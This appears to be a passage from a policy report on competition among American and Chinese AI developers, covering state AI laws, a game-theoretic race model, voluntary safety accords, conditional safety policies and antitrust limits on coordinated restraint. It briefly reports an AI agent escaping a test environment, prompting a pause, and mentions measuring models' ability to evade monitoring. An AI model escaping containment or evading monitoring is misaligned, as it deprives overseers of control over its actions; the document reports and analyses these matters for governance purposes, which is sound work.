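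Replacing a leading American developer would be easier than the small number of companies suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic are so closely matched in ability, though OpenAI might lack the computers to serve all of Anthropic's customers. The American government has been willing to restrict a leading model, using export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. Asia Society observes that this may have encouraged other countries to consider Chinese open-weight models. The crowded Chinese field thus limits how much an American restriction can achieve abroad.

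State laws add mandatory duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reported in November that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. The act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

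A revenue threshold spares small companies and gives the regulator a short list to watch. It would work less well in China, where companies with modest sales train very capable models. At their pace in the first half of 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax would each have annual revenue below $300 million, so a Chinese copy of the New York law would not yet have covered GLM-5.3 or M4. But Z.ai's revenue had grown fivefold in a year, so it might soon cross the threshold.

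The fines are small. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, and Mills gives the same maximum for California. A company at the $500 million threshold earns that much in less than a day. Even if the regulator were certain to discover a violation, the fine alone would not deter a company that could gain several million dollars by releasing a model a week early. Bad publicity may cost the company more, particularly if business customers can switch to an equally good model.

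From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit each year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July as the first such requirement in any state. The number of audits grows with the number of developers, so a new rival does not reduce anyone else's chance of being inspected. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the audits have the same weakness as New York's car inspections.

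Each company has more to gain from lobbying when there are few of them. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry 120 million yuan and the campaign for it would cost 20 million. If three equal companies made up the industry, each would save 40 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With twelve, each would save only 10 million, so they would have to share the cost. The number of companies in China does not offer much protection against lobbying because their sales are unequal. A company with half of the sales could expect to save about 60 million, well above the cost of the campaign.

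Vipra and Korinek fear that market concentration will lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Companies may ask for weaker rules or for strict ones that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In the European Union, Google, Microsoft and others pressed for rules on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that make them.

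The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had drafted a confidential AI bill and had been circulating it in Congress, and that Politico then published it. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

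That test would make the threat of a block less believable, because officials would need strong evidence about a model that its developer understands much better than they do. The bill would also override some state laws, possibly including duties that California, New York and Illinois have just introduced. Anthropic said this part of the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

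## Can many developers agree on restraint as a few can?

Developers could escape a race by agreeing to slow down together or to run the same tests before each release. The agreement has to include every company that could profit by breaking it. Members must also be able to detect breaches, and each must expect to gain more by keeping it than by cheating.

An agreement on restraint gets harder to keep as more developers join. Suppose that equal developers share profits of 1,200 million yuan a year and agree to test every model for an extra month. One of them cheats, releases early and takes a tenth of each rival's profit. With two developers, the cheat adds 60 million to its own 600 million, a gain of 10 per cent. With twelve, it adds 110 million to its own 100 million, more than doubling its profit. Each developer also gains less from restraint. If the extra month prevents accidents that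 would cost the industry 120 million, each of two developers saves 60 million, but each of twelve saves only 10 million.

Near parity makes restraint easier in one respect, because no developer has to give up a commanding lead. But developers with equally good models can differ in their finances, and a month's delay does far more financial harm to Z.ai, which depends on model sales, than to Alibaba.

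### Two firms and a safety threshold

Firms can sometimes restrain each other without a contract or government intervention. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two firms can do this. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk λ per year of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

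A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βR), where A is its own capability, R is its rival's, and β is smaller than α, so a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than equal progress by its rival lowers it. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β a year. If both pace, meaning they stay level with the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of only g(α − β), but they face no risk.

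Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth. If λ is smaller than this, both firms prefer to race, and neither would keep a promise to pace forever.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. If λ is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while whatever the rival does, so constant racing by both firms cannot last. If λ lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can pace if each expects the other to race forever after any breach, but both will race if each expects the other to race anyway.

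These formulas apply when the risk is the same at every height above the threshold. The table applies them to invented numbers. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 82 per cent (α = 0.6), a year of its rival's progress cuts it by 39 per cent (β = 0.5), safety advances at half of full speed, and the discount rate is 15 per cent a year.

| Annual risk above the threshold (per cent) | What two firms can sustain | Longest time progress can stay hidden before pacing fails |
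|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Racing only | Pacing fails even if nothing is hidden |
| 6 | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 10 | Racing or pacing | 22 months |
| 20 | Racing or pacing | 6 years |
| Above 30 | Pacing | No limit |

The last column comes from a version of the model in which a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new system. A firm that breaks the agreement can race alone until its rival finds out. The rival can then race too but cannot close the gap, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster happens. A longer delay in detection gives that firm a bigger lead and so a stronger temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work.

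Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 30 per cent to 2.5 and 15 per cent. Firms that put off an agreement may no longer want one later. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

### From two firms to ten

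The model has only two firms, so applying it to ten means extending its logic. The lower cutoff need not change with more firms. If ten firms could see each other's progress immediately, and nine rivals together reduced a firm's profit as much as one does in the model, each firm would still choose between a future in which everybody paces and one in which everybody races.

The upper cutoff would help much less. With two firms, a leader that slows down avoids the danger until its rival catches up. With ten closely matched firms, the next one is probably just behind, so a leader that slows down on its own gains little time. If two firms share the lead, neither can remove the danger by slowing down, because the other is still above the threshold.

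The threat to end the agreement if anyone breaks it also becomes less believable. If a small developer broke the rule slightly, the other nine could punish it only by abandoning an arrangement that benefits them all. They might prefer to ignore the breach, and the small developer could expect this. Each firm would also have to watch nine internal research programmes instead of one. This would be difficult in China, where companies can use unfiled models internally and publish little about them.

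### What a few American developers have agreed

Six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

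The accord sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results and puts no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore finds that it would not slow the race in the model described earlier, although audits might lead developers to do more safety work. If all three developers raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The probability would fall further if the developers did not respond to the lower risk by racing faster.

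One developer's restraint also achieves little in that model. If one of the three slowed to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two would cut the share of computing they devote to capability from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three to the rule.

Small groups can reach a deal quickly partly because they leave others out. Amazon and Microsoft also train models but are not among the six signatories. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 came out of a White House meeting with the largest companies, and smaller developers were unhappy with the result, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

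OpenAI has since proposed limits on capability itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

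The proposal includes a way to compare developers by their models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower figure. OpenAI published its own figures in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

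Anthropic responded within two weeks by publishing its own curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also objected to using the measure as a limit. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

A limit on prediction alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 model, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker of the two. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted text better but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their figures look worse without weakening their models, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned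 behaviour. Kaplan would also track each finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

This exchange shows an advantage of having few developers. After OpenAI gave up some secrecy, only one rival had to reply for the two leading developers to see more of each other's progress. If one of twelve developers published its figures, the other eleven could use them and publish nothing in return.

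### Promises that depend on rivals

American developers had already made a stronger promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among 16 companies that promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company could choose for itself. All four later published policies under which a rival's behaviour could change what they had to do.

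| Developer and policy | What a rival's behaviour could change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta, February 2025 | The strictest threshold applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could take Meta's below it |
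| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept a narrower promise to consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the danger was serious. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by a single company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

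A conditional promise still has some value. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts because each firm will race if the other does. OpenAI also attached conditions to its clause, including a promise to acknowledge any change publicly. But if any single developer can trigger the clause, the promise becomes weaker as the field grows. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent with three rivals and 46 per cent with twelve. Chinese developers could also trigger the American clauses if their models became dangerous enough.

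A company may pause to protect itself from its own model, even when its rivals have not promised to do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

### Seventeen signatures in China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Z.ai and DeepSeek, also signed joint safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is CAICT. They promised to set up risk-management teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and support research on the dangers of advanced AI. Like the American accord, the commitments were voluntary and did not limit the speed of development.

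The alliance restated the commitments in 2025, and DeepSeek did not sign the second version. DeepSeek continued to release models, so a company could evidently stay out without losing its place in the market. It still did some safety work in 2026, when it paid Concordia AI to assess a model and published a risk policy.

The evidence on compliance is poor. The promise of openness is the easiest for outsiders to check, and the early record on it is weak. Few Chinese models come with published safety results, and Tencent's system card for Hy4 appeared almost two years after the company signed. The promise of red-teaming is harder to judge, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what a company does from its signature, and perhaps equally little from the absence of DeepSeek's.

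These commitments still show that many developers can agree to a common text. If 17 companies negotiated in pairs, they would need 136 conversations, but they need only 17 if they work through an alliance. CAICT can draft one document, invite every company to sign it, and give each some assurance that its competitors have received the same request.

A state-backed alliance could also help developers detect hidden progress. DeepSeek would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to Moonshot, but might show it to a state institute that promised to keep the details secret. The institute could then tell the other developers whether DeepSeek was keeping the agreement, without revealing how the model worked. Officials could also turn a voluntary promise into a condition of filing a model with regulators.

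The alliance brings twelve companies together, but it does not make them or the state want restraint. CAICT cannot order a company to stop, and recruiting many signatories favours promises that everyone finds easy to accept. A government that fears falling behind the United States may not want its alliance to negotiate a slowdown.

### Would fewer developers help?

If agreement is easier among a few, a government could encourage mergers or let weaker developers fail. Several race models support this. In Gan's model, two developers are considerably safer than three. But each developer has the same computing power however many there are, so the comparison fits a developer closing better than two merging. A merged company would keep both supplies of chips and might advance faster than either did before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed, and in their model a few large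 firms put a smaller share into speed than many small firms do. In Polborn's model, however, two is the most dangerous number of players.

A common rule can reduce the risk of catastrophe more than removing a competitor would. Gan finds that with three developers, even a rule that could delay the most advanced AI by no more than 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 per cent, less than with two developers and no rule.

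Mergers also give private companies more power. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* states that "no one company or oligopoly should determine or control the economy". Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has warned about both losing control of AI and leaving it in the hands of a few. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice. These statements are not simply a defence of OpenAI's own position, since it would be one of the few, but a company facing demands to break it up would have reason to make them.

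The effect on prices depends on which companies merge. If Alibaba merged with Z.ai, its nearest rival in paid access to language models, the concentration index for that market would rise by twice the product of their percentage shares (2 × 46.6 × 10.6), or about 990 points. Under the American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated, as this one already is. A merger between two developers with 2 per cent each would add only 8 points. Combining the smallest developers would therefore hardly affect prices, and it would leave fewer companies to bring into an agreement and fewer places where an accident could start.

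Outside scrutiny would probably suffer more. If a platform bought several small developers and closed their models, researchers would lose access to the weights and have fewer developers to compare, making a careless one harder to spot. The remaining Chinese companies would also still be racing American ones.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back a product are usually breaking the law, because buyers lose the benefit of competition. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, and forbids trade associations from organising such agreements. It allows exceptions, for example for common standards or projects in the public interest, but only if the companies show that the agreement does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefit. The AI Industry Alliance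 could probably defend a shared red-teaming method more easily than a six-month pause in training.

American law draws a similar line. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Price agreements are not weighed this way. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited by Gan, has warned that this may raise antitrust concerns.

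An agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law even if they call it a safety measure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because a few companies can also agree to do less for safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

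The law also makes it harder to detect cheating. To check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace, a developer needs to know what the rival is training and when it will finish. Sharing these plans carries legal risk because competitors could use them to coordinate prices or releases. An independent evaluator that collects the plans and reports only breaches would make cheating easier to detect and reduce the risk of such coordination.

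A government can avoid much of this difficulty by making the rule itself. Developers then don't have to trust one another or persuade a court that their agreement is harmless, and a company can't gain an advantage by refusing to sign. The accord leaves open turning its four layers into law. In Gan's model, that would make the audits compulsory, but each developer would still be free to race. A law meant to slow the race would therefore have to limit speed or capability directly.

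Binding rules can favour the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents' profits. Requiring every developer to hire 50 safety specialists would cost ByteDance little but might ruin a start-up. A rule that applied only to models above a certain level of ability would spare most small companies, but it would have to cover any small company that trained a dangerous model, which is a realistic possibility in China.

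A national rule also applies only within that country, so Chinese developers bound by a strict rule would still face American competitors, and vice versa. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries, and a government that could bind all its own developers would be closer to a single player in their model. Two governments might then be able to agree even if two dozen companies could not, but each would need some way to find out what the other's developers were training before deployment.
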